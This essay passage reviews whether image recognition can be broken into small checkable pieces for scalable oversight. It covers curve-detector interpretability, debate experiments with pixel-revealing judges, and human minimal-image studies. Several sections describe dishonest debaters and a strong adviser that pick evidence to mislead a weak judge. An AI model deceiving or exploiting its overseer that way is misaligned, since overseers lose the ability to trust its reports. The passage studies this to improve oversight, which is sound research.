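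One neuron in a middle layer responds to cars. Its strongest inputs come from neurons that respond to wheels and windows, and the weights are highest for wheels at the bottom of the region and windows at the top. Like the description of flaps on the rounded shape, this combines features with a relation between them. The network also has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Neurons for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues noted that the network could have just detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and they were somewhat surprised that it didn't.

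They found the same sort of assembly lower down. Neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels get much of their input from neurons for smaller curves, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. The positive weights lie along an arc, so the neuron responds when small curves lie at each point along the arc, each pointing in the right direction. A person who sees two replies at a time could imitate this by adding up the 25 weighted values in 24 steps. But that person would only be doing arithmetic, and would need to be given the weights.

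*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most thorough study of visual features in a network, examined ten of these neurons. It tested them on drawn curves, rotated photographs and hundreds of images that one of the researchers had sorted by hand. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves in a certain direction, and colour, brightness and texture have little effect. When a neuron responded to images that the researcher had marked as having no curve, closer inspection often revealed a faint one that he had missed. However, a barely visible change in a drawn curve can drastically alter a neuron's response.

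In *Curve Circuits*, the same group (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds up to curves. They then used the main ideas to write a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers, as a replacement for the curve detectors. When the researchers drew curves with a range of radii and directions, the artificial neurons responded approximately as the original ones did. This shows that people can understand a learned visual feature well enough to rebuild it, though not how well a network would classify photographs with the replacement installed. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the questions of how well anyone can hand-code curve detectors, whether the code can include colour, and how much of the performance it can recover.

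### Could people have written them?

Researchers have explained only a small part of any vision network in this way. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had only scratched the surface of a single model, which dates from 2014, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published a complete account of it. The ten curve neurons are about 1% of the 1,056 neurons in the model's first five layers, and the *Curve Detectors* team spent months on them after expecting to need a week. The team noted that the basics were clear at first glance, as they usually are. Researchers can see at a glance what a neuron responds to, but a group of people doing its job would also need to know how it computes that response.

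The ten curve neurons cover most directions but leave two wide gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how a second network, trained on five billion samples of the first network's activity, separated out features that no single neuron represents. Some of these features are curve detectors that fill in gaps, and listing the first network's features neuron by neuron would have missed them.

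Features like these are evidence that descriptions of parts can add up to the name of an object, at least approximately and in some places, which supports decomposition in principle. They don't show that people could have written the descriptions from scratch, because researchers found them by inspecting a network that already worked. The researchers could read every weight and test each neuron on as many images as they liked, so they were in the same position as someone who breaks down a photograph after seeing all of it.

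Olah and colleagues also found neurons that respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. These neurons seem to help the network find the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers considered this feature simple and natural once they understood it, but nobody had thought of it beforehand. People who asked only about features they could think of would never have asked about it.

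Other neurons don't correspond to any description that a person would choose. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One layer after the car neuron, the network spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues think this saves space, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place and later layers can distinguish them. A group of people with only 100 descriptions might also have reason to let one word stand for two unrelated things. But they would then be using a code, and their ordinary understanding of the word would help them little.

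The artificial curve neurons come closest to showing that people can write such features, but the people who made them could copy from the trained network. A stricter test would be to give people photographs and ask them to write a curve detector without looking inside a network. Computer vision specialists had tried to do this for decades, and *Curve Detectors* describes finding curves across a wide variety of natural images as arguably still an unsolved problem for their methods.

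## What does arguing over single pixels show?

Computer vision specialists have struggled to write rules that find a curve, but anyone who can see a picture can point to the curves in it. In 2018 Christiano tried a game that takes advantage of this. Two debaters look at a photograph, and a judge who cannot see it must decide what it shows. One debater says it's a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disputes the ears, the first supports the claim with a simpler one, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at.

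Geoffrey Irving's thinking about debate inspired this game. Christiano played three rounds and concluded that the honest debater can win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification can classify images. The debate produces a tree that leads from a claim about an animal down to claims about pixels, and amplification could follow the same tree from the pixels up to the animal. Wei Dai replied that people can tell lookalike faces apart without being able to explain how.

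### Why one path can stand for a tree

The full case for an answer is a tree of every argument for it, every objection, and every reply, which is too much for any judge to read. Irving and colleagues argue that the judge doesn't need to read it all if both debaters are strong, because each will attack the other's weakest point. The single line of argument that results is then evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, someone who barely knows Go can watch two professionals play and infer from the score which one is probably better, without understanding the moves.

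For example, suppose one debater says that a picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 300 bright pixels, and the other says 310. The judge asks both to count the left and right halves separately. Since their totals differ, their counts must differ for at least one half, and the debate moves to a half where they disagree. After ten halvings they disagree about one pixel, and the judge looks at it. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to settle how many prime numbers there are below a very large number, with a judge who only adds, subtracts and finally checks whether one number is prime.

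"AI Safety via Debate" also shows that, with perfect debaters and a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Amplification can in theory settle the same questions, but that result allows its tree of questions to be exponentially large, whereas a debate always follows one path through the tree.

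### Checking a claim and finding one

Counting works just as well from single pixels up. Amplification would look at all 1,024 pixels and add the results in pairs, which takes 2,047 queries. The same tree of queries works for every picture, so nobody has to decide where to look.

A debater who describes the cat's ear by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees in a certain place has already recognized the cat at a glance and picked a feature that should convince the judge. But the first agent in meta-execution has only the label PICTURE and must reach the ear by asking questions.

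Suppose agents search a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels for the best candidate for an ear. The tip could be at any of 1,024 positions, and the ear could point in any of 16 directions and be any of four sizes, which makes 65,536 candidates. In a debate, one debater names a candidate, the other names a better one if there is one, and the judge compares the two. Amplification has to compare candidates in pairs until one is left, which takes 65,535 comparisons in a tree 16 levels deep. Irving and colleagues make the same point using the choice of the best place for a holiday.

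The search itself is feasible. With 10⁹ operations in total, the figure in Christiano's example, the group could use about 15,000 on each candidate. But somebody first has to think to look for ears, and the group would need a similar search for every other feature that might matter. It would also have to decide what the results mean, since roofs and folded napkins have sharp corners too. In a debate, the opponent can see that the corner belongs to a roof and will point that out.

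Irving and colleagues recognized this advantage of debate. They divide amplification into three jobs: answering questions, breaking a question into sub-questions, and combining the replies. In the simplest version, a model learns to break questions down by imitating people, so it can't be expected to ask anything that people wouldn't think of. Debaters learn by competing, and can find a telling point that no person would have found. Irving and colleagues propose training the model that asks the questions to expose inconsistencies in the answers. For images, a model that sees the whole picture would then suggest where to look, and overseers would check a few pixels at a time. That would probably work better, but the group would be relying on a trained model to find the evidence.

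Christiano's three rounds are therefore reasonable evidence that an ordinary photograph of a cat supports short chains of claims that a judge can check. They are much weaker evidence about whether people who see only fragments could find those claims. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical analysis, describes the two schemes in terms that fit this distinction. Debate narrows to a claim that is easy to verify, while under "factored cognition", a close relative of amplification, a person must divide the task.

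### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The first experiment by Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, white on black. It involved no people or words. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to name a digit from a few non-black pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four, compared with about 10% for guessing.

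In the game, two debating programs see the whole digit. One argues for the true label and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel each until they reach a total of six or four, and they can't misreport a pixel. The judge sees only those pixels and their positions. The debaters chose each move by search rather than learning. They simulated 10,000 continuations per move and consulted the judge to see how each would end, so they played almost perfectly against that judge.

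The researchers ran two versions. In one, the liar has to name the false digit at the start, and the judge only compares the two digits in dispute. In the other, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, and can change the lie as the game goes on. These are the judge's accuracies:

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar names the lie first |
|---|---|---|---|
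| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column is the closer comparison with random pixels, since the judge chooses among all ten digits in both, and it shows gains of 11.5 and 15 percentage points. The last column is the well-known result, but it isn't directly comparable with the first because the liar names a lie first, which leaves the judge only two digits to choose between. The researchers made up for part of this by playing nine games for each image, one for each possible lie, and counting the image as a loss if any lie succeeded. But the honest debater could show different pixels in each game, so the 88.9% doesn't mean that there was usually one set of six pixels from which the judge could name the digit.

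Committing to a lie matters because it reduces what the honest debater has to refute. A liar who must defend "this is a 6" can't switch to "this is an 8" when a pixel turns up where no 6 would have one. The successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. This may be an artefact of the rules, which didn't allow debaters to reveal black pixels. The best proof that a digit isn't an 8 would be a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke.

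Saunders calculated that an overseer with 10⁸ possible inputs could also see six arbitrary greyscale pixels, but he assumed 16 shades and a fixed patch. The judge of digits sees six pixels from anywhere in a 28 by 28 image, which can be placed in about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways, even before counting shades of grey. With 255 non-black shades, there are around 10²⁹ possible inputs, close to the 10³⁰ at which Christiano felt fairly unsafe. Much of what the judge learns comes from where the pixels are. A strictly low-bandwidth overseer couldn't take in all six pixels at once and would have to split them among several queries.

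The experiment shows that well-chosen evidence is more useful than random evidence, even when an opponent chooses half of it. Irving and colleagues' intuition is that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly support the truth than ones that convincingly support a lie. They did not compare debate with the obvious alternative, a single program that sees the image and picks all six pixels.

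### Is it a cat or a dog?

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version of Christiano's game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, while a judge sees a blank rectangle. The debaters talk freely and may lie. They can draw boxes, which the judge sees on the blank rectangle, and each can reveal one pixel per game.

In a typical game, the honest debater says that the centre of a small box is the cat's green eye. The liar can't accept this and claims that the photograph shows a dog in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater points out that a blade of grass would continue above or below the box. The liar has to keep inventing details that fit everything said so far, until the two make incompatible claims about a single pixel.

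Irving and colleagues considered the limit of one revealed pixel unimportant, because a debater can state the colour of any number of pixels. If one statement is false, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who doesn't reveal it in effect accepts the statement. In their informal games the honest debater usually won. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie quickly. They left formal experiments for later.

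People who played the game afterwards found it less decisive. One regular player, who became more optimistic about debate overall, reported that the debaters seldom disagreed about the pixels themselves and mostly argued about what they meant. In a photograph of a black cat, a liar could point to the dark fur on its chest, call that the nose, and describe a Labrador. Both sides would agree that the pixels there were dark, so revealing one would settle nothing. In another game, a debater revealed a dark grey pixel and reported its colour correctly, but misinterpreted it as part of a pupil. The opponent responded by revealing a nearby pixel that was almost black.

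Some features suited the game much better than others. The shape of a pupil worked because a tall narrow box and a square box differ at particular pixels. Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but a single pale pixel could be a whisker, a white hair or a reflection. Some games depended on knowledge that the judge might lack. One honest debater won by describing a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs don't have. A confident liar could invent an equally specific fact about coats, and the judge couldn't detect the lie by checking pixels.

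Another dispute concerned small lies. A liar could describe a picture of a dog that differs only slightly from the real photograph at every pixel, so that no single pixel would reveal a blatant lie. One answer is for the judge to insist on exact colour values, so that even a slight difference is provable. But if the debaters dictate thousands of exact values, the judge effectively receives the whole picture. That might identify the liar, but it wouldn't help with tasks where the judge has little time or wouldn't understand the full evidence anyway.

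Real uncertainty caused a different problem. Two people once debated a drawing that could be a cat or a dog. One saw a cat and the other a dog, but each thought they had been assigned to lie, so each argued for the opposite of what they believed. They disagreed about how to add up the ears, nose and fur, each of which counted a little for one animal or the other, so they had no single pixel to argue over.

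Irving and colleagues list this among their worries, since a debate follows one line of evidence while many judgments combine several. They suggest that one debater state how strong each piece of evidence is and what it all adds up to, and that the other attack whichever part is wrong. This works perfectly if the pieces combine by addition. For example, a curve neuron in a vision network adds up weighted inputs from neurons that detect smaller curves, so debaters could argue about a single term of the sum. But people who judge that an animal looks more like a cat usually can't list the terms behind their judgment.

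In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes worked with Irving and colleagues at OpenAI on debates between people about physics puzzles. Free discussion in words also went badly, even with able and motivated judges, because the dishonest side could dodge questions or exploit ambiguity. In one illustration, a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each part seems defensible alone, but both count 5. A debater could do the same with a stroke that crosses the middle of a digit, by counting it once in each half.

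The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question an earlier version of the opponent, which doesn't know how the argument has developed since, and show the judge any inconsistency. Meta-execution has a similar rule, which allows an agent to be asked a question in the state it was in before a conversation. Amplification would need cross-examination less as a defence against lying, since nobody in the tree is supposed to lie, but agents could still double-count the stroke by accident. Cross-examination did not help with arguments so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls these obfuscated arguments.

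### Four cells out of 36

A 2026 replication, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, compared debate with a single adviser who names a class and then picks all the evidence for it. The 2018 experiment had not made this comparison. The researchers divided each image into a grid of 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. A computer can try all 58,905 ways to choose the four cells.

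The images came from three collections with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each collection appeared in its original form and in a whitened form, which makes six variants. Whitening gives all ten classes the same average image and the same correlations between pairs of pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels then does no better than chance, so a classifier has to use more complex patterns to do better.

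As in 2018, the judge was a small network trained on randomly chosen evidence. The researchers trained a second network of the same design on complete images to show what was achievable. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a frozen judge, meaning one that doesn't learn from the game:

| Images | Complete image | Ideal four cells | Random four cells | Average over all choices | Single adviser | Debate |
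|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, whitened | 99.7 | 99.7 | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 90.5 | 90.5 | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, whitened | 97.0 | 96.8 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Photographs | 70.9 | 70.2 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Photographs, whitened | 69.6 | 67.4 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

For the adviser and debate, the figures show how often the adviser or first debater named the correct class. In debate, the two sides take turns revealing cells, two each.

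The most striking results are in the column for the ideal four cells, where the judge gets only a ninth of the image but almost matches a network given the whole image, even on photographs. But the researchers used that network's answer to choose the cells. For each image, they searched all 58,905 choices for the one that made the judge most confident of the class the network had named. With so many choices, a search can find informative evidence, but it can also find evidence that just happens to push the judge toward that class. The judge probably made many of the same mistakes as the full-image network too, since their accuracies are nearly the same. The figures for the single adviser show how easily the judge could be pushed. On whitened clothing, the most convincing four cells in the image supported a wrong class almost half the time.

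Small pieces of an image can therefore be enough for a right answer when someone who already knows the answer selects them. This is a weaker claim than saying that four cells contain proof of what the image shows.

The column of averages is more relevant to amplification. The researchers average the judge's outputs over every possible set of four cells, so nobody selects which cells it sees. This is like a vote among a group whose members each see a small random part of the picture. The average closes 85% of the gap between a single random view and the complete image on digits, but only 31% on photographs. A vote ignores how the pieces fit together, which evidently matters more for photographs of animals than for digits.

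A vote of this kind can work with a small fraction of the possible views. With a slightly different judge, averaging 144 random views of each photograph gave 45.8%, and averaging all 58,905 gave 46.1%. Each member of the group still sees too much to meet Christiano's stricter limit. If a query can involve any of the 58,905 sets of positions, an overseer with 10⁸ possible inputs could distinguish only about six appearances for each cell.

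### A stronger adviser can be a worse one

The researchers also varied how hard the adviser tried to convince the judge. At full strength, the adviser shows the four cells that make the judge most confident. At lower strengths, it is a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top options, such as the best ten or thousand. At the lowest strength, it picks at random from the whole list, and its choice of class is the same as the averaged vote.

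As the adviser grew stronger, it named the right class less often on all six variants, with a drop of 3.1 percentage points on ordinary digits and 22.8 on whitened ones. A strong adviser searches for the evidence that will most sway the judge, and sometimes finds a rare set of cells that misleads a judge who expects random evidence. Debate at full strength stayed within about four points of the averaged vote, because an opponent who can see the image has an incentive to counter such evidence. It beat the full-strength adviser by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

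Debate's lead is smaller when each method is taken at its best strength, which is the fairer comparison because a weak adviser did better than a strong one. Debate was then ahead by less than one point on four variants and by at most 2.9 points on any. The single adviser was ahead on four of the six when the measure was whether the judge itself picked the right class from the cells. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* concludes that the opponent mainly prevented the adviser from exploiting the judge, and that the back-and-forth added little.

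Next, the researchers let the judge learn. After each game, they adjusted it toward the true answer, so that it came to know what sort of evidence the players would choose. These judges could also see the class that the adviser or debater had named. Each method could examine 1,296 possible plays for each image, and the ranges cover three ways of scoring the debate. The judge's accuracy was as follows:

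| Images | Single adviser | Debate, two cells per turn | Debate, one cell per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.4% | 93.3% to 94.1% | 88.3% to 88.9% |
| Clothing, whitened | 75.5% | 75.3% to 76.1% | 65.5% to 67.5% |

Debate had no clear advantage, and the version with more turns did worse, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. In a smaller test on photographs, debate with two cells per turn was about one point ahead, probably by chance. The judges had learned to believe the named class almost always, but they had also learned to withhold confidence when the cells showed that the adviser was lying, and this kept the adviser mostly honest.

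When the judges couldn't see the named class, the single adviser still did better on digits than the best debate, with 95.8% against 92.3%. The best debate fell to 87.0% when these judges didn't know which debater had revealed which cells.

One scoring rule in this version let the second debater name the same class as the first. Once both agreed, neither had any reason to reveal useful cells. The judge's accuracy fell to about 58%, roughly what random cells would give, even though the first debater named the right digit in up to 94% of cases. A group that breaks perception into short questions could have a similar problem if it rewards agents for agreement, since agents who agree early have no reason to pass on what they see.

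The researchers also tried a minimal form of language, in which the player could send one bit with each cell, a yes or no without any agreed meaning. Accuracy hardly changed. The players mostly used the bits to repeat the class they had named, which the judge already knew. People who reply "a line rises to a point" already share a vocabulary, so this result is only slight evidence against short messages. It does suggest that players won't reliably develop a useful vocabulary just because they can send messages.

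### What pixels leave out

Debates over text have gone better. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilful, but less accurate as a single adviser did. The judge in that first comparison was poor and believed the adviser about 90% of the time. But debate kept its advantage when researchers trained a better-calibrated judge, unlike in the image experiment. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* likewise found that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained, but not when a single adviser was.

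The difference likely arises because random pieces of these images are already informative. The averaged vote identifies most digits, so an opponent can add little. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a particular question about it, so the choice of passage matters far more. Text also lets debaters explain things. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) argues that debaters in such experiments should ideally differ from the judge in ability as well as in what they can see. A judge of pixels lacks information, and a few more pixels would help it as much as any argument. Someone else's reasoning is more useful to a judge who has all the evidence but can't work through it.

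The success with text doesn't carry over to amplification very well, because those debates no longer follow a tree. In the format described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the debaters work out for themselves how to argue, and the judge weighs the entire exchange, which an overseer limited to a few pixels or words couldn't do.

In all of these image experiments, the people or programs choosing the evidence could see the whole picture. The 2018 debaters saw the entire digit, and the people who argued about cats saw the entire image. The 2026 advisers saw every cell and could test thousands of selections on the judge before showing one. To test amplification, an agent would have to start with four cells, or none, and use earlier replies to choose which cells to ask about next, as Olson's digit program does with its evolved strategy.

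## How much can people tell from a small piece of an image?

A small neural network judged the evidence in most of the image debates, so those experiments are a poor guide to what a person could recognize from a fragment. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) measured this directly in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, by looking for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognize. Their results give a rough idea of how much a person needs to see to recognize something at a glance.

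### The smallest recognizable patches

The researchers started from ten pictures of things such as a ship, an eagle, a horse and a man's suit. Each picture was 50 by 50 samples, which are in effect pixels. If at least half the people shown a patch named it correctly, the researchers made five reduced versions of it. Four cropped the patch by 20%, each toward a different corner, and the fifth kept the whole patch but lowered its resolution by 20%. They repeated this with every version that people still recognized. They counted a patch as minimal when none of its five versions reached 50% recognition.

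Each participant saw only one patch from each picture, since a larger patch would have given away the answer to a smaller one. The search therefore needed many people, and about 14,000 took part online, viewing 3,553 different patches between them. A later paper, *Full interpretation of minimal images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2017), puts the number of participants at more than 15,000. If about 30 people saw each patch, the ten pictures required roughly 107,000 judgements.

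The minimal patches averaged about 15 samples on each side, so a typical one had about 225 samples, compared with 2,500 in the original picture. Some showed a single part of an object in detail, while others showed more of the object at a lower resolution.

Recognition fell sharply just below this size. In nine pairs that Ben-Yosef and colleagues reproduce, between 64% and 93% of viewers recognized the minimal patch, and at most 17% recognized the reduced version. The average difference was 71 percentage points. The drop looks steeper than it would for a typical small cut, because the researchers compared each minimal patch with its least recognized reduced version and because the cuts were not tiny. If the 20% applies to each side, a patch of 15 by 15 samples shrinks to 12 by 12 and loses 36% of its samples. Even so, few people would expect one such cut to make so large a difference.

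The position of a patch also matters. A window of 15 by 15 samples can sit in 1,296 places on a 50 by 50 picture, and in many of them it would contain nothing that anyone could name. A fixed grid could split a recognizable patch.

### Do machines have the same threshold?

For the computer models of the time, the average drop on the patches chosen by testing people was only 14 points, though it varied a lot. One reason is that the models often failed to recognize even the minimal patches. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lacked.

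Later work supports only part of that conclusion. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, pointed out that the original comparison used patches at the limit of what people could recognize, which need not be the limit for a machine. They repeated the search on the same pictures using a network called BagNet-33 instead of people. On the resulting patches, the network's confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99 on average, even though they compared each patch with the reduced version that scored highest. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes. In 3,492 of 5,000 test images, confidence fell by more than 0.5 between one size and the next, a difference of two pixels in width.

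So networks can have a sharp threshold too, but the figures for people and machines measure different things. A fall of 0.99 is a change in one network's confidence, whereas a fall of 71 points means that most of a group of people stopped recognizing the patch at the same step. Since different people viewed the two versions, the human result also shows that people largely agree on what they need to see, which is different from what networks need. There seems to be no published test of models from 2025 and 2026 on the patches from the human search, so it is unclear whether those models would recognize them.

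Networks can also fail on pieces that are far from minimal. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested every square region of several sizes in 500 photographs, looking for regions where shifting the window by one pixel, or shrinking it by two, changed a network's answer from right to wrong or the reverse. For ResNet, a widely used network, this happened in almost 8% of regions whose sides were one fifth the length of the photograph's shorter side, and in almost 2% of regions whose sides were four fifths of that length. People recognized both versions about equally often. If trained models replace people in meta-execution, a model in charge of a region might change its answer because somebody drew the border one pixel further to the left.

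### What people see inside a patch

People who recognize a minimal patch can usually describe its contents too. One patch in the study by Ben-Yosef and colleagues shows only the area around the collar of a man in a suit. Viewers could point out the knot and both edges of the tie, both sides of the neck, the shoulder line, and the border between suit and shirt. When the researchers reduced the patch a little further, viewers could no longer say what it showed or identify the parts.

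This is a problem for a tree in which one person identifies the tie knot and another then infers the suit. People can recognize the knot within the patch, but someone who saw only the few samples that form it probably wouldn't know what they were. That person could still pass on "tie knot" as one of several possible readings. The experiments don't show whether people do something similar in their heads. They show that recognizing the patch and identifying its parts succeed or fail together when people have unlimited time, but not which happens first.

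The pairs of patches also help identify which relations matter. If people recognize one patch but not a slightly smaller one, whatever disappeared between the two was probably important. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) describes inferring relations in this way. Ben-Yosef and colleagues used such pairs to build a program that looks for a set of contours, points and regions in the right arrangement. Most earlier programs of this type recorded only where the parts lay relative to each other. A few also recorded whether two contours end at the same point, whether they are parallel, or whether one region contains another, but Ben-Yosef and colleagues used a larger set of relations. Their program can also reject false matches, such as a patch that looks like a horse's head overall but lacks the expected parts inside it.

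Some of Ben-Yosef and colleagues' reasons for working on small regions apply equally to short questions. Photographs of whole horses differ enormously, but the same small region of two horses can look much alike and contains few parts to identify. An object also has many overlapping regions that people can recognize separately, so hiding one does little harm to recognition. The researchers were in effect breaking perception into pieces, but they stopped at the smallest pieces that people could still interpret.

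### Fifteen samples and the safety limit

Those pieces are far larger than a low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to see. With 16 shades of grey, 225 samples can form 16²²⁵ patterns, or about 10²⁷¹. Christiano felt fairly unsafe even at 10³⁰. Like the earlier counts of pixel patterns, this count overstates the problem because it includes patterns that are just static.

A rough calculation shows how much leaving out the static could help. Describing an arbitrary patch takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers, with four for each of its 225 samples. Suppose neighbouring samples were so alike that one bit was enough to settle each new sample once the earlier ones were known. There would still be 2²²⁵ patches, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. Staying within 10³⁰ patches would allow each sample to add only 0.44 bits on average. Photographs are very repetitive, but minimal patches are likely to be among their less repetitive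 parts, since people can't recognize them if even a little of the image is lost. Limiting the overseer to common inputs wouldn't help much either, because almost every patch of this size in a new photograph would never have occurred before in exactly that form.

People can get something from much less. Searston, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *How Low Can You Go?*, reduced paintings, birds and faces to a few coloured squares. People could tell categories apart, such as hawks from owls, well above chance when each picture had only four pixels. After seeing a series of pictures reduced to a single pixel each, they could pick out the ones they had seen before slightly better than chance. Searston and colleagues also describe an experiment by Antonio Torralba in which people sorted pictures of scenes into 12 categories, such as kitchen, office, forest and beach. The table sets these results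 beside the number of possible pictures, again assuming 16 levels for each grey or colour value:

| What a person sees | Result | Possible pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 pixels, colour | Tells two categories apart above chance | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 by 4 pixels, colour | Names 18.4% of scenes (chance is 8.3%) | 6 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 15 by 15 samples, grey | At least half of viewers name the object | 10²⁷¹ |
| 32 by 32 pixels, colour | Names 81.8% of scenes | 10³⁶⁹⁹ |

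Only the first row is within 10³⁰, so an overseer under the stricter rules can give a hint about a scene's colours but can't recognize an object at a glance. The group would have to recognize objects by combining reports about smaller pieces.

The comparison rules out the easiest version of the scheme, where people at the bottom of the tree recognize bits of cat as they would in everyday life and the tree only has to combine their answers. It doesn't prove that the group would fail. A minimal patch contains just enough for somebody to name the object without help, while a person in a tree only has to answer their own question, which may be about one edge. The calculation also doesn't show that patches of 15 by 15 samples are dangerous, because the limits were only rough guesses and a grey smudge that looks like a tie is unlikely to harm anyone.

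### Putting the pieces to a vote

Leaving aside the security limit, *Recognizing Jumbled Images* (Parikh, 2011) tested how much a group of people can recognize when their separate judgements are simply added up. The pictures showed eight kinds of outdoor scene, eight kinds of room and six kinds of object. Parikh divided each picture into square blocks and shuffled them, which kept all the local detail but removed the layout. The outdoor scenes and objects had 144 blocks, each about 21 pixels wide, and the rooms had 36 larger ones.

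People can often recognize such pictures. In *Human vs. computer in scene and object recognition*, Borji and Itti report that people were 65.1%, 56.1% and 49.7% accurate on the three collections, where guessing would give 12.5% or 16.7%. People did significantly better when the pictures were intact. For the outdoor scenes, accuracy did not change significantly when three quarters of the blocks were removed, presumably because the parts of a scene such as a forest look alike.

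Parikh then showed the blocks one at a time. Ten people looked at each block and chose the category of the picture it came from. They were right more often than chance but much less often than when they saw the whole jumbled picture. Many blocks from the pictures of objects were empty background. Parikh split each block's vote among the categories in proportion to how many viewers chose each one, and the category with the largest total over the 36 blocks won. Each picture therefore took 360 judgements from people who didn't know each other's answers.

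The winner of the vote matched the label that people gave the whole jumbled picture about as often as people agreed with each other. It also predicted many of their mistakes. Predictions based only on the block that viewers agreed on most were less accurate, so the weak votes from the other blocks helped. A simple program that sorted blocks into 500 types by colour and texture, then took the same kind of vote, did about as well as the human voters.

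For this comparison, Parikh deliberately selected 160 pictures that everyone could name when intact and that got consistent answers when jumbled. Those answers were correct for 132 of the pictures. The agreement with the vote would probably be lower on more confusing pictures. Still, the result is good evidence about what a vote can achieve. Without the layout, seeing all the blocks together seems to give people little that they couldn't get by adding up separate impressions. People are more accurate when they can see the layout, and a vote can't reproduce that improvement.

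### Adding up evidence from patches

The voters in Parikh's experiment had at most eight categories to choose from. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, applied the same idea to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Their networks, called BagNets, examine each patch of a photograph separately and give it a number for every category, which says how strongly the patch supports that category. The score of a category c is the average over all N patches:

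score(c) = (e(c, patch 1) + e(c, patch 2) + … + e(c, patch N)) / N

The network's answer is the category with the highest score. It never uses the positions of the patches, so shuffling them would not change the answer. Brendel and Bethge built versions that use patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, taken from photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. A 33-by-33 patch covers about 2% of the photograph, and a 17-by-17 patch covers about 0.6%.

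The usual measure for comparing such networks is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's five highest scores:

| Classifier | What it can combine | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best systems with hand-designed local features | Counts of features | up to 75% |
| BagNet, patches of 17 by 17 | Sum over patches | 80.5% |
| BagNet, patches of 33 by 33 | Sum over patches | 87.6% |
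| VGG-16, an ordinary network from 2014 | The whole photograph | 90.1% |
| Best classifiers since about 2021 | The whole photograph | nearly 99% |

The 17-pixel version is as accurate as AlexNet, the network that began the switch to learned features in 2012. Adding up the results from 33-pixel patches brings accuracy within three points of VGG-16's, but this version still makes about ten times as many errors as the best recent classifiers.

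In a side experiment, Brendel and Bethge replaced each score for how strongly a patch suggests a category with a yes or a no, depending on whether the score was above a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the version with 33-pixel patches lost only 3 to 4 points of accuracy. This is encouraging for a scheme that relies on short answers, because the people at the bottom of a tree might only need to say whether a patch suggests a flamingo, not how strongly. Someone would still have to ask about each of the 1,000 categories.

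But people would have to know which patches are evidence for each label, which the network learned from more than a million labelled photographs. Its best evidence for a tench, a large fish, is often fingers in front of something green, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. It recognizes grooms mainly by the place where a suit meets a neck, and book jackets by their lettering. A person who knew fish but not this collection of photographs would not have taken a patch showing fingers as evidence of a tench. A group that searched labelled pictures for such rules would be learning how people tend to photograph each thing.

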